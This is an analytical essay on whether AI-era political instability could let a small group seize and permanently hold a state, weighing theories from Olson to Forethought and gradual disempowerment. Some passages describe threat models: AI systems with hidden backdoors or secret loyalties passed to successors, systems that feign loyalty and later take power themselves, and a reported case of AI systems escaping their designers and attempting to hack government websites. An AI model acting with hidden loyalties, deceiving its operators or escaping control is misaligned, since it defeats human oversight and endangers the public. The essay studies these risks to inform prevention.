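# Political instability during rapid technological change as a route to catastrophe

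## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some researchers argue that political instability during rapid technological change is one way advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a permanent catastrophe for humanity. The account begins with ordinary political trouble. People lose their jobs and stop believing what they read, governments fail to keep up with events, and in the disorder a person or a small group takes control of a state. Most past usurpers eventually lost power, partly because they depended on soldiers, officials and police who could stop obeying. AI systems able to do the work of those people would end that dependence, so a usurper might keep power permanently.

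The argument has four links:

1. Fast technological change disrupts how a society works, fights or communicates.
2. That disruption causes political instability.
3. Instability raises the odds that someone seizes power.
4. A seizure made with advanced AI becomes a lasting catastrophe.

Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. A technology may spread slowly enough for firms and workers to adjust. A government may cushion a fast change with pensions, schooling and new laws. Riots may end in an election. Someone may seize a state with the help of AI and lose it ten years later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a chain like this needs its own evidence or theory, and that support for one step does not carry over to the whole. It is easy to overlook this here because historians have plenty of material on technology and unrest,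 while nobody has yet seized a state with advanced AI.

If each of the four links has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 6% chance. At 80% per link, the chance is about 41%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the links' probabilities probably rise and fall together, because very fast AI progress would both cause more disruption at the start of the chain and give a usurper better tools at the end.

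### Instability, unrest and regimes

A technological transition is a period when a new general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy, such as steam or electricity) changes the way much of a society works, fights or communicates. Political instability is a raised chance that people will bring down a government, or break its rules, by unconstitutional means. The term covers mass unrest and paralysed institutions.

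If instability means a higher chance of unconstitutional change, as in the second definition, then the third link is close to true by definition and we learn very little from it. To make the link testable, a researcher has to measure instability by something other than seizures of power, such as strikes, riots or deadlocked parliaments, and then check whether seizures follow.

Unrest, a change of government and a change of regime are also distinct, though people often confuse them. Unrest is disruption in streets and workplaces, such as riots and strikes. A change of government puts different people in office. A change of regime alters the rules by which anyone gets into office and stays there. France had unrest without either kind of change in May 1968, when millions of workers went on strike, and the governing party won a landslide election in June. In Nigeria in 1985, one general, Ibrahim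 Babangida, overthrew another, Muhammadu Buhari, which changed the government but left military rule in place. The regime can also change while the leader stays in office, as happened in Peru in 1992. A study showing that a new machine led to riots therefore does not show that it changed a government or a regime.

### Four ways to seize a state

A seizure of power is a person or small group taking control of a state in breach of its rules. It comes in four forms:

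- A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of government. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973.
- A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to stay in office or escape limits on the office. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and suspended the constitution in April 1992, with the army behind him.
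- A captured revolution begins with a mass uprising and ends with a small group holding the state. Strikes and mutinies brought down the Russian tsar in February 1917; the Bolsheviks took power in October and soon dispersed an elected assembly in which they had no majority.
- Completed backsliding is the end point of democratic backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks on power by an elected government. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency at the polls in 1998, and by 2024 his successor Nicolás Maduro could stay in office after a vote that the opposition's published tallies showed him losing.

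The last form fits the definition least well because many of its individual steps may be lawful. The breach occurs when there is no longer a lawful way to remove the government.

Pew Research Center (2017) reported that 77 countries had experienced at least one successful coup since the Second World War. Electoral support does not give a government much protection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% only six months before the coup that ended 46 years of democratic rule in Chile.

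The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built a widely used dataset partly because earlier work had not said how coups differ from other action against a regime. They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state "to unseat the sitting executive". Statistics drawn from the dataset therefore leave out self-coups (in which the executive seizes power), revolutions led by outsiders, and slow backsliding. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which is a sensible threshold for studying coups but far short of the permanence in the fourth link.

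An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Despite the name, it can take any of the four forms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how people might use hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, political subversion or cyberattacks to seize power with an automated army. These people could be foreign enemies, staff at the companies that build the systems, or leaders already in office.

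### When a seizure counts as a catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts the same definition and notes Ord's two other examples: an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, which is the outcome the seizure argument concerns.

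Because this definition requires the harm to be permanent, it excludes even the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century, which killed millions of people but ended or can still end. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that a concentration of power, or even a disaster on the scale of a civilization, counts as existential only with a further argument about why people could not recover. This further condition is usually called lock-in, which means that a political order becomes so secure that nothing inside or outside it can change it for a very long time.

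Two other dangers have similar outcomes but different causes. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, gain control of society against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any single seizure of power. The seizure argument does not require misalignment. The danger it describes comes from the people who operate the AI systems, so it applies even if every system does exactly what they want.

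### Direct dangers and risk factors

Riots or a paralysed parliament could not destroy humanity by themselves, as an asteroid could. Ord calls something of this kind a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, explain the term as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make a catastrophe more probable or leave people less able to respond to one. They argue that AI is already a risk factor, through its effects on the balance of power and the reliability of information, and that it can be one without reaching human-level intelligence. Political instability could be a risk factor in both ways, since it may invite a seizure of power and also cripple the institutions that would have dealt with it.

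Ord measures a risk factor by imagining it gone. In symbols, the contribution of a factor F to the risk of a catastrophe C is

P(C) − P(C if F were removed).

Ord's example is war between great powers. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that removing all chance of such a war would cut the existential risk of the coming century by about a tenth. He puts that risk at one in six, so such a war accounts for about one in sixty, far more than the direct risk from asteroids. The shares of different factors need not add up to the whole, because the factors overlap and removing one means that removing the next achieves less.

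Instability's contribution to the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship is how much lower that risk would be if the transition went smoothly. Counting the whole risk would overstate this contribution considerably, because people also seize power in calm times.

Ord also sees two ways to misuse his idea. Almost any social problem turns out to be a risk factor for something, which can lead people to relabel whatever they were already working on. And he is wary of stories that require two disasters to coincide, because two unrelated events that each have a one in a hundred chance of happening will coincide only once in ten thousand. This objection is weaker when the events share a cause, and the seizure argument claims that AI is a cause of both. But a proponent has to demonstrate that connection with more than a vivid story.

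*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" paths to catastrophe, and illustrates the second with manipulation, economic destabilization, surveillance and lost trust building on one another. Bales's "polycrisis" of interacting harms is similar to the accumulative path. A seizure of power during a transition would have elements of both, with a slow build-up followed by a moment when somebody acts.

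### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort dangers differently, by how the harm comes about. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with a faked video made to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They object that both categories describe only the last step before the harm. They therefore add a third, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation and incentives in ways that push even the competent and well-meaning towards bad outcomes.

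Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways before the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing whether a cause is structural by asking if the risk would have stayed roughly the same had one person behaved differently. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

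By this test, the first two links of the seizure argument are structural, because a firm that automates its offices, a platform that promotes whatever holds attention and a ministry that takes three years to write a rule can together unsettle a country without any of them intending to. The later links involve deliberate misuse, because somebody decides to seize the state and orders AI systems to help. Arresting that person would stop the attempt, but the conditions that encouraged it would remain and someone else could try. Even if the country became calm, the AI systems would still be available to anyone willing to use them in quiet times.

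Such mixtures may well be the norm. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that most AI risks have some structural cause, and cites the researcher Sam Clarke's distinction between AI risks with structural causes and non-AI risks that AI partly causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also treats structural risk as overlapping with misuse and accident. The seizure argument falls into both of Clarke's categories. In it, AI is both a source of disorder and the usurper's tool, but either role could occur without the other. AI might unsettle a country whose plotters then use only tanks, or a president might use AI to seize power in a country that AI has barely disturbed.

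### What instability might contribute

"Instability raises the odds of a seizure" can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

Disorder may give an opportunity to people who already want power. The Bolsheviks had wanted it for years, and by October 1917 the government could find few troops to defend it. Disorder may also create the motive. Thailand's army took power in May 2014 after months of political violence and turmoil, according to Pew Research Center, and its commanders said they were restoring order, though what plotters say is weak evidence of why they acted. Finally, disorder may weaken resistance. When Fujimori shut Peru's Congress in 1992, the country had an insurgency and had just been through hyperinflation, and polls found that most Peruvians approved of the closure.

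If disorder mainly creates opportunity, seizures of power should cluster in the worst weeks of a crisis, and ending the crisis quickly should prevent many of them. If disorder creates the motive, it adds to the number of people willing to act, including officers who would otherwise have stayed out of politics. Weakened resistance has a slower effect, because a crisis can discredit courts, parties and newspapers and so make a seizure easier years later, after order has returned. A simple comparison of dates would miss that connection.

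### Telling cause from coincidence

Even when unrest and a seizure of power happen close together, the timing is weak evidence that the unrest caused the seizure. Plotters sometimes stir up disorder to justify a seizure they are already planning, and a lost war or a collapse in prices can cause both. The earlier links in the causal chain have the same problem. If riots were common where employers had installed new machines, the machines may have caused the riots, or employers may have bought the machines because their workers were already restive.

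Historians cannot rerun events without the machines, so economists and political scientists often look for an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause, has no connection with the other causes of the outcome, and can affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Rainfall is a standard example in studies of whether falling incomes cause unrest. Drought lowers incomes in a farming region, and neither rioters nor ministers control the weather. Suppose drought cuts incomes by 10% on average and raises the chance of a riot by three percentage points. Dividing three by 10 gives 0.3 percentage points of extra risk for each 1% of lost income.

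The division is valid only if rain works through income alone. If heavy rain also keeps crowds at home or washes out the roads that troops use, the estimate is wrong. No calculation on the same data can fully rule out such effects, so the researcher has to argue against them from knowledge of the place. The result also describes only places where rain affects incomes, so it may be a poor guide to a city of office workers.

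## The case that upheaval lets a small group seize power

The case that AI could unsettle a country badly enough for a small group to take it over rests on three ideas, the earliest of which comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) argued that rapid economic growth makes revolt more likely because it uproots people from the places, trades and families that gave them a position in society. Western governments in the 1950s and early 1960s often gave aid to poor countries in the belief that growth would prevent revolution. Olson accepted that rich countries may be more stable than poor ones, but he thought this policy confused the level of a country's wealth with the speed of its growth.

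### Growth, institutions and frustrated elites

In Olson's account, fast growth comes from new methods of production, which raise some people's incomes and make other people's skills worthless. The losers have a grievance, and they feel it more sharply when their neighbours are doing well. The winners can also threaten stability, because the newly rich often have less status and political influence than other rich people, and so have a reason to want different rules. Both groups have also lost many of the ties to kin, village, caste or guild that once supported and restrained them.

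Olson added that losers can outnumber winners even while average income rises. Suppose 100 households each earn 10 units a year. Growth then doubles the income of 20 households, leaves another 20 unchanged and cuts the remaining 60 to 9 units. Average income rises by 14%, but most households earn 10% less.

This doesn't explain why some fast-growing countries stay calm. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave an answer in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), where he argued that disorder follows when people enter politics faster than institutions can absorb them. He set this out as three ratios:

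- social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social mobilization here means people moving to cities, learning to read and following the news, which raises their expectations of life. Institutionalization is how firmly parties, legislatures and courts are established. Nobody can measure these factors on a common scale, so the ratios show only the direction of each factor's effect. The last ratio matters most for the argument about seizing power. It implies that millions of people can become politically active without disorder if their country's parties and parliament are strong enough to deal with their demands.

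Huntington used the word "praetorian" for societies that lack such institutions. In these societies, each group presses its claims with the means it has. The rich use money, workers strike, students riot and soldiers stage coups. On this view, soldiers in unstable countries can seize power because they have the most effective weapon and no accepted authority settles disputes between groups. Officers there need not be more ambitious than officers elsewhere.

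The complexity scientist Peter Turchin explains who could lead the discontented, which Olson's account does not. *End Times* (2023) describes "elite overproduction", in which a society produces more people who expect positions of power than it has positions to give them. Those who miss out may have money, education and contacts, and some of them turn against the system that excluded them. One of his examples is Hong Xiuquan, who repeatedly failed the Chinese imperial examinations and went on to lead the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which tens of millions of people died.

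In an earlier book, *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin multiplied three quantities to get an index of political stress:

political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

Because he multiplies the three factors, stress stays low if any one of them is close to zero, while doubling all three raises it eightfold. AI could raise all three. If AI systems take over the work of junior lawyers, analysts and officials, there will be fewer elite jobs while universities go on producing graduates who want them. Lost wages would add to mass discontent, and lost income tax would strain the state's finances unless the government found something else to tax.

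### Why AI might be a bigger shock than the factory

The obvious reply is that countries have been through automation before and most of them survived it. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, answers that there was nothing mild about the earlier waves. Industrialization caused political upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and in his account it avoided catastrophe partly because governments responded with drastic changes such as universal suffrage, pensions, unemployment insurance and public schooling. He then gives four reasons why AI could be harder to absorb:

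- It automates thinking. Factory machines took over manual tasks, and displaced workers could move into jobs that needed more intelligence. Carvalho doubts there will be higher rungs on that ladder once AI systems can do cognitive work too.
- It is general. One AI system may be able to do a great many kinds of work, whereas each industrial machine did a few.
- It scales across the world at once, because customers can use it over the internet. A handful of firms in Silicon Valley and China could supply much of the world's cognitive labour.
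- It matters for national security all the time. Governments took over factories during major wars, but AI has military uses that give them a reason to stay close to its makers in peacetime.

Carvalho also argues that the institutions that calmed industrial society are now in poor shape. Productivity has grown more slowly since the mid-2000s, birth rates have fallen, voters oppose the immigration that might offset the decline in births, and rich people and companies can move to avoid taxes. If he is right, a second great displacement would hit countries already struggling to pay for the safety net built in response to the first. They would also be reluctant to slow AI down, since they are counting on it for growth.

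Carvalho describes three "amplifiers", mechanisms that could make the political effects of AI much larger than its direct effects on jobs. In the second, he writes that throughout history the owners of capital have needed workers, and governments have needed large populations to produce goods and fight wars. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence. Even if AI made countries rich enough to pay for any safety net, elites would then have little reason to fund public education or a universal basic income, and some reason to undo the reforms they had already conceded.

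Economic concentration is another amplifier. In Carvalho's account, competition with China and the need for growth lead governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies use that advantage to buy up much of the rest of the economy, and worries about security then draw them into partnership with the state. Eventually they could withhold critical services from a whole country, which he likens to a national strike. But he says this depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. He thought that had already become less certain in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download.

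The remaining amplifier is a collapse in human productivity, in which people stop investing in skills because they expect machines to surpass them. This seems the weakest of the three, because Carvalho's evidence from the game of Go supports both this story and its opposite. He writes that Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired and spoke of an opponent "that cannot be defeated". But he also reports that other players studied the machines' moves, changed how they played, and in 2023 found a weakness that let one of them beat a top program.

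Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and he accepts that AI may resemble earlier automation. He also says the path he describes is "not a conspiracy" because people adapt to the AI economy step by step, each seeing only a little way ahead. This makes his scenario closer to gradual disempowerment than to a coup. His work supports the seizure argument by giving a reason to expect a large shock and a reason why the powerful might stop caring about everyone else, but it doesn't identify a group that would seize power.

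### How separate harms could become one crisis

Unlike Carvalho, who follows one large process, Bales begins with many smaller ones. He assumes a future that resembles the present in some important ways. Many governments and companies still share power, and none can act with impunity against the rest of the world. Change is faster than now but slow enough for people, with AI tools and more agile institutions, to engage with it. AI agents are common, but none has a limitless goal that would lead it to grab every available resource. He also assumes that AI keeps improving rapidly and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. He doesn't defend these assumptions, and his conclusions depend on them.

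Bales's first claim, HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. He lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of these need to happen, as long as enough do. He admits that the count depends partly on how one divides things up, since disinformation could be counted as seven harms, one for each day of the week. He leaves out AI's benefits because he is studying what happens when things go badly.

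INTERACTION is the claim that these harms do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. In symbols, if H is the total harm and h₁ to hₙ are the harms the factors would do in isolation, then

H ≫ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

Bales's main reason is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks and a wave of job losses would each do 10 units of damage if nobody responded, and a country can normally prevent 80% of the damage from either. If the two waves come at different times, they do 2 units of damage each, or 4 in total. If they come together and the country can prevent only 50%, they do 5 units each, or 10 in total.

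He describes four ways this weakening could happen, starting with the social contract, the terms on which people accept the existing order. Here he draws on Turchin's account of frustrated elites and similar work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rising inequality draws more people into the contest for elite positions and alienates the public, whose support those who lose the contest can then use against the existing elite. The conflict can cause long periods of instability and sudden events such as coup attempts, and it reduces state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

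A society can also run out of capacity. Bales's example is the Covid pandemic in Britain, which at its peaks left the health service little room for anything else. Repeated disasters can wear people down until they stop using even the resources they have.

Elites may fail to act because their money protects them. They are less affected by an accident that closes a public hospital if they use a private one, or by street violence if they live in a gated community. The people with the most power to fix such problems would then be slow to notice them and have little reason to fix them.

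Disinformation can do similar damage by making it hard for people to agree on what the problems are. Bales expects this to be worse when AI is also changing the world so quickly that even careful people struggle to keep up.

Bales adds that harms can reinforce each other in a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy, the resulting unemployment might alienate people, and alienated people might be easier to deceive. If each round does half as much new harm as the one before, the total comes to twice the initial harm, but it rises to ten times if each round does nine-tenths as much. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI. Bales also notes that one harm might prevent others, for example if a dramatic accident persuaded governments to regulate AI carefully.

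Bales's last claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined damage could be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He offers three routes to it: extreme concentration of power, a slow loss of human control as people delegate more and more decisions, and a takeover by AI systems. On the first route, a few people and countries get most of the benefits of AI, autocrats gain autonomous armies and better surveillance, and a divided public and weakened institutions can't stop them. Early advantages then grow, because those with the best access to AI use it to get more power. Here Bales drops his opening assumption that many actors share power, which he meant to describe only the starting point.

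He thinks a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to deserve study, but says he hasn't shown it to be inevitable or even more likely than not. He also doesn't claim to have established that anyone should already be working to prevent it, though he suggests that such work would do best to focus on concentrated power and on keeping societies able to respond.

### From a weak state to a strong one

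Bales's model seems to contradict itself, because the disorder comes from states that are too weak to cope, but the dictatorship at the end is very strong. He responds in a footnote that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or that it might first weaken a state, which could allow an authoritarian coup, after which the new rulers use AI to make the state strong. Nearly all of his argument about how a group could seize power is in that footnote, which describes a possible sequence but gives no evidence that events would follow it.

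In another footnote, Bales cites the view that the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in the south, so one strike could capture much of it. He uses the example to explain how AI systems might take control, but the reasoning applies equally well to human plotters. If ministries, police and army all came to depend on one AI system, a group that captured it would gain control over all of them at once.

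The research organization Forethought comes closer to treating upheaval as a cause of coups. Its long report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mostly about how AI could give plotters the means to succeed, but a passage headed "Creating turmoil" covers the background conditions. It lists job losses, sharper competition between countries, divisive new questions such as whether AI systems should have rights, and new catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. The report then says that earlier work has linked this kind of upheaval to both coups and backsliding, but it gives the link only one sentence and a footnote.

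Forethought also says that political instability might lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from parliament or the public. In responding to disorder, a government could therefore adopt the AI systems that later make a seizure of power possible, before anyone has planned one. Forethought also suggests that many people who might take power are opportunists, who would act only if they found themselves able to do so easily. If so, a crisis could be dangerous even in a country with no committed plotters.

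A crisis might also get a would-be autocrat elected. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* ("AI populism and the hyper-authoritarian spiral"), Matthew Botvinick (2026) argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would make it an instrument of absolute domination. He thinks that asking whether we can control the machines may distract us from asking how to control the people who will use them to govern us. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

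Botvinick thinks the public has reason to worry. In a paper finished in February 2025, Bales described AI's hacking skills as rudimentary. By December 2026, Botvinick was writing that AI systems had escaped their designers and tried to hack government websites. He wants federal legislation urgently, so that companies don't compete by cutting corners on safety. But he complains that much of the American debate has turned into plain indignation at data centres and the heads of AI companies, and that a story about corrupt oligarchs imposing their will on "real Americans" dominated the 2026 midterm campaign.

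Botvinick works for one of the companies that people are angry with, so a reader might discount his view of the anger somewhat. The writer Astra Taylor is far more hopeful about the same anger. In a June 2026 interview, whose transcript The New Republic published under a headline saying that opposition to data centres can save democracy, she calls that opposition a huge opportunity for the Democratic Party. Both expect anger at AI to change who governs, but they differ over whether it will produce leaders who limit the power AI gives to governments and companies, or leaders who want that power for themselves. Anger alone doesn't determine which kind of leader wins, because a candidate can denounce AI companies sincerely or merely to win office. Either kind would inherit whatever AI systems the state already has.

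### Seizures of power or only more unrest

The writers in this group argue in most detail for the early steps of the chain. Carvalho and Bales both give reasons to expect AI to disrupt work and politics, but both set out to explore bad outcomes, so we can't use their reasons to judge how likely those outcomes are. Theorists have long linked disruption to instability. But Olson and Huntington wrote mainly about industrializing or newly independent countries, and it is an assumption that their ideas apply to rich, ageing democracies. Turchin's index gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its measure of mass mobilization rises with the share of people in their twenties, which is fairly low in most rich countries today.

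The step from instability to a seizure of power has the least support. Of the older theories, Huntington's comes closest to predicting seizures of power, since it explains why soldiers intervene when other institutions are weak. This implies that the same shock should cause coups where parties and courts are weak, but perhaps only strikes and elections driven by anger where they are strong. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which has old institutions and has never had a successful military coup. Huntington's theory would predict a seizure there only if AI first weakened those institutions, which is roughly what Bales's four mechanisms describe.

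Turchin's theory predicts that more people will be willing to challenge the existing order, but not that one of them will win. He counts Britain in the Chartist period, when millions of people signed petitions for the vote, among the crises that a ruling class defused by reform. Frustrated elites may also get in each other's way. Suppose plotters in some group of countries normally make 10 attempts to seize power in a decade, and five succeed. If upheaval doubles the attempts to 20, but rivalry and confusion cut the success rate from a half to a quarter, there would still be five seizures, though people in those countries would live through more violence.

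The older theories also describe different people from those AI would help most. Olson's uprooted workers and Turchin's failed candidates are outsiders, while the people best placed to seize a state with AI are insiders, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. Upheaval caused by outsiders could still help insiders, most simply by giving a president an excuse for emergency rule. Outsiders could also become insiders by winning an election, as Botvinick fears. Or advanced AI could become cheap enough for outsiders to use, in which case Carvalho expects economic power to be less concentrated. That would help more challengers, but it would also help their opponents. Emergency rule seems to me the most plausible of these three connections, because outsiders would only have to cause trouble.

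Finally, the argument requires enough disorder to stop courts, parties and the public from resisting, but not so much that the usurper loses the data centres, electricity and skilled staff that AI depends on. Proponents could reply that data centres are easier to guard than a whole country, and that a country can have a paralysed parliament and a working power grid. That seems right, and it suggests that deadlocked institutions and a disillusioned public would help an AI-equipped usurper more than rioting would.

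## Three views that give upheaval a smaller part

If a usurper gains more from a deadlocked parliament than from riots, they may not need disorder at all. Some researchers think AI's capabilities alone could make a seizure of power possible, even in a stable country (the capability view). Others expect people to lose their power without anyone seizing it (the disempowerment view). A third group expects institutions to adapt to AI as they adapted to electricity, at least in rich democracies (the absorption view).

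### Capability without disorder

The capability view starts from the fact that every ruler, even a dictator, depends on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse an order, and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups treats the possibility of refusal as a crucial check on power throughout history. That possibility also helps explain why mature democracies rarely have coups. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so even an officer who wants a coup has reason to think it would fail.

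If a plot needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, all ten will join only about 11% of the time. If it needs three, all three will join about 51% of the time, and if it needs none, no commander can block it by refusing. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and the gap between needing ten and needing three is probably smaller.

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could end the need for cooperation. It defines advanced AI as systems that outperform top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking.

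- AI systems may be loyal to the leaders of institutions. A president, a general or the head of a company could replace staff with systems that obey them, and might want this for everyday reasons long before thinking of a coup.
- AI systems may have secret loyalties. A system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems come to design their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
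- A few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rivals normally keep each other in check, but they can't do so if one group has far better AI advisers and hackers than everyone else.

Loyalty to leaders is hard to rule out, because leaders have legitimate authority and somebody has to define its limits. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. That training doesn't settle what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

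A small group could gain the means to seize power without any disorder. Competition can push armies to automate in peacetime, and rising costs can shrink the number of companies able to build the best systems. Once AI can do AI research, a company may need few human researchers, which would give its senior leaders nearly exclusive access to the most capable systems. Some past plotters succeeded with a few battalions by keeping other forces from intervening, so a coup wouldn't need a fully automated army.

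Wealth and stability would give little protection against this kind of coup. A rich democracy relies on soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and an automated army would replace those soldiers. The most exposed country might even be one of the richest and most stable, because companies build the most advanced AI in such countries. This would reverse the usual pattern, in which coups happen mostly in poor countries.

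In this account, crises still matter, but mostly before anyone attempts a coup. Unrest might lead a president to use emergency powers to bring in AI. Forethought expects the threat of war to have a similar effect, because a government that fears losing may decide that defeat would be worse than deploying badly tested military AI. An arms race might speed up the army's automation even while life at home stayed peaceful.

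If Forethought is right, instability may contribute little to the total risk. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup during a turbulent transition and an 8% chance during a smooth one. By Ord's measure, instability accounts for two percentage points. Nobody has data that could settle these numbers, and someone who holds the upheaval view might put the chance in a smooth transition at 3%, in which case instability would account for seven points.

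Other writers doubt that AI could replace a usurper's supporters so neatly. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents can't be moved by loyalty or honour and may act against the regime that uses them. It also predicts that automation will make authoritarian states less secure by leaving many of their citizens redundant and disaffected.

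Forethought's partial answer about loyalty is that a coup relying on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal might well succeed until the systems took power themselves. Their disloyalty would hurt the usurper without helping anyone else.

### Losing power with nobody seizing it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that depends less on upheaval. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work, so whoever runs them has to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. This need may matter more than voting, and we easily overlook it because it has always existed.

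In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can spend because they can work. If AI systems did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would get less of their revenue from their citizens' work. They would also need fewer human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and fewer human judges and officials, who use discretion in applying the law.

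This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Workers may also stop investing in skills, as Carvalho feared, which makes them easier to replace. Companies that profit from the change can then spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would put pressure on governments not to protect human work.

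Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. In the relative case, elections would continue. But politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, so winning an election would give them little control.

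Unrest plays almost the opposite role here to its role in the upheaval view. Kulveit and colleagues see protest and the threat of revolt as restraints on government, and they fear a state that can predict and stop protests before they have any effect. A country on its way to disempowerment could therefore look unusually stable, with low crime and a growing economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a fall in strikes and riots as AI spreads might be a bad sign.

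They argue mostly from incentives and offer few measurements of how far the process has gone. They also assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. Serious unrest could interrupt that progress, for instance by bringing to power a government that restricts AI. A seizure of power could also follow disempowerment, if years of lost influence left people too weak to resist a single usurper.

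Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson make a similar argument about the spread of democracy. In their account, elites resist giving ordinary people the vote, but give way when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from revolt. Industry made voters less of a threat, because a government can divide a landlord's estate among farmers fairly easily, but breaking up a car factory would damage it, and the owner could build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Industry also made revolt more of a threat, because people in crowded cities could organize protests more easily, and governments needed mass armies of ordinary men, who might demand political rights in return for fighting.

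In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that automation would undo much of this. Like Carvalho, he expects elites to lose interest in concessions once they don't need workers. Strikes would lose their force, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from a crowd. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because many people would be without work, depend on welfare payments, and might vote for heavy redistribution. Such redistribution would disrupt the economy less than breaking up a factory does today.

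Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. This record is limited evidence about democracy's future, because some trends have reversed after a couple of centuries, as democracy did in ancient Greece, while others have lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. His case therefore rests more on the economic theory, though he warns that such theories are very hard to confirm. He was also forecasting over several centuries, so his argument doesn't depend on a sudden shock or a plot.

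### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work because their income comes mainly from rents on oil or minerals. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments become more independent of their people. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

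Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this "The Intelligence Curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that they named it after the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a similar comparison and propose that governments pass a tax on the use of AI models before losing the incentive to look after their citizens.

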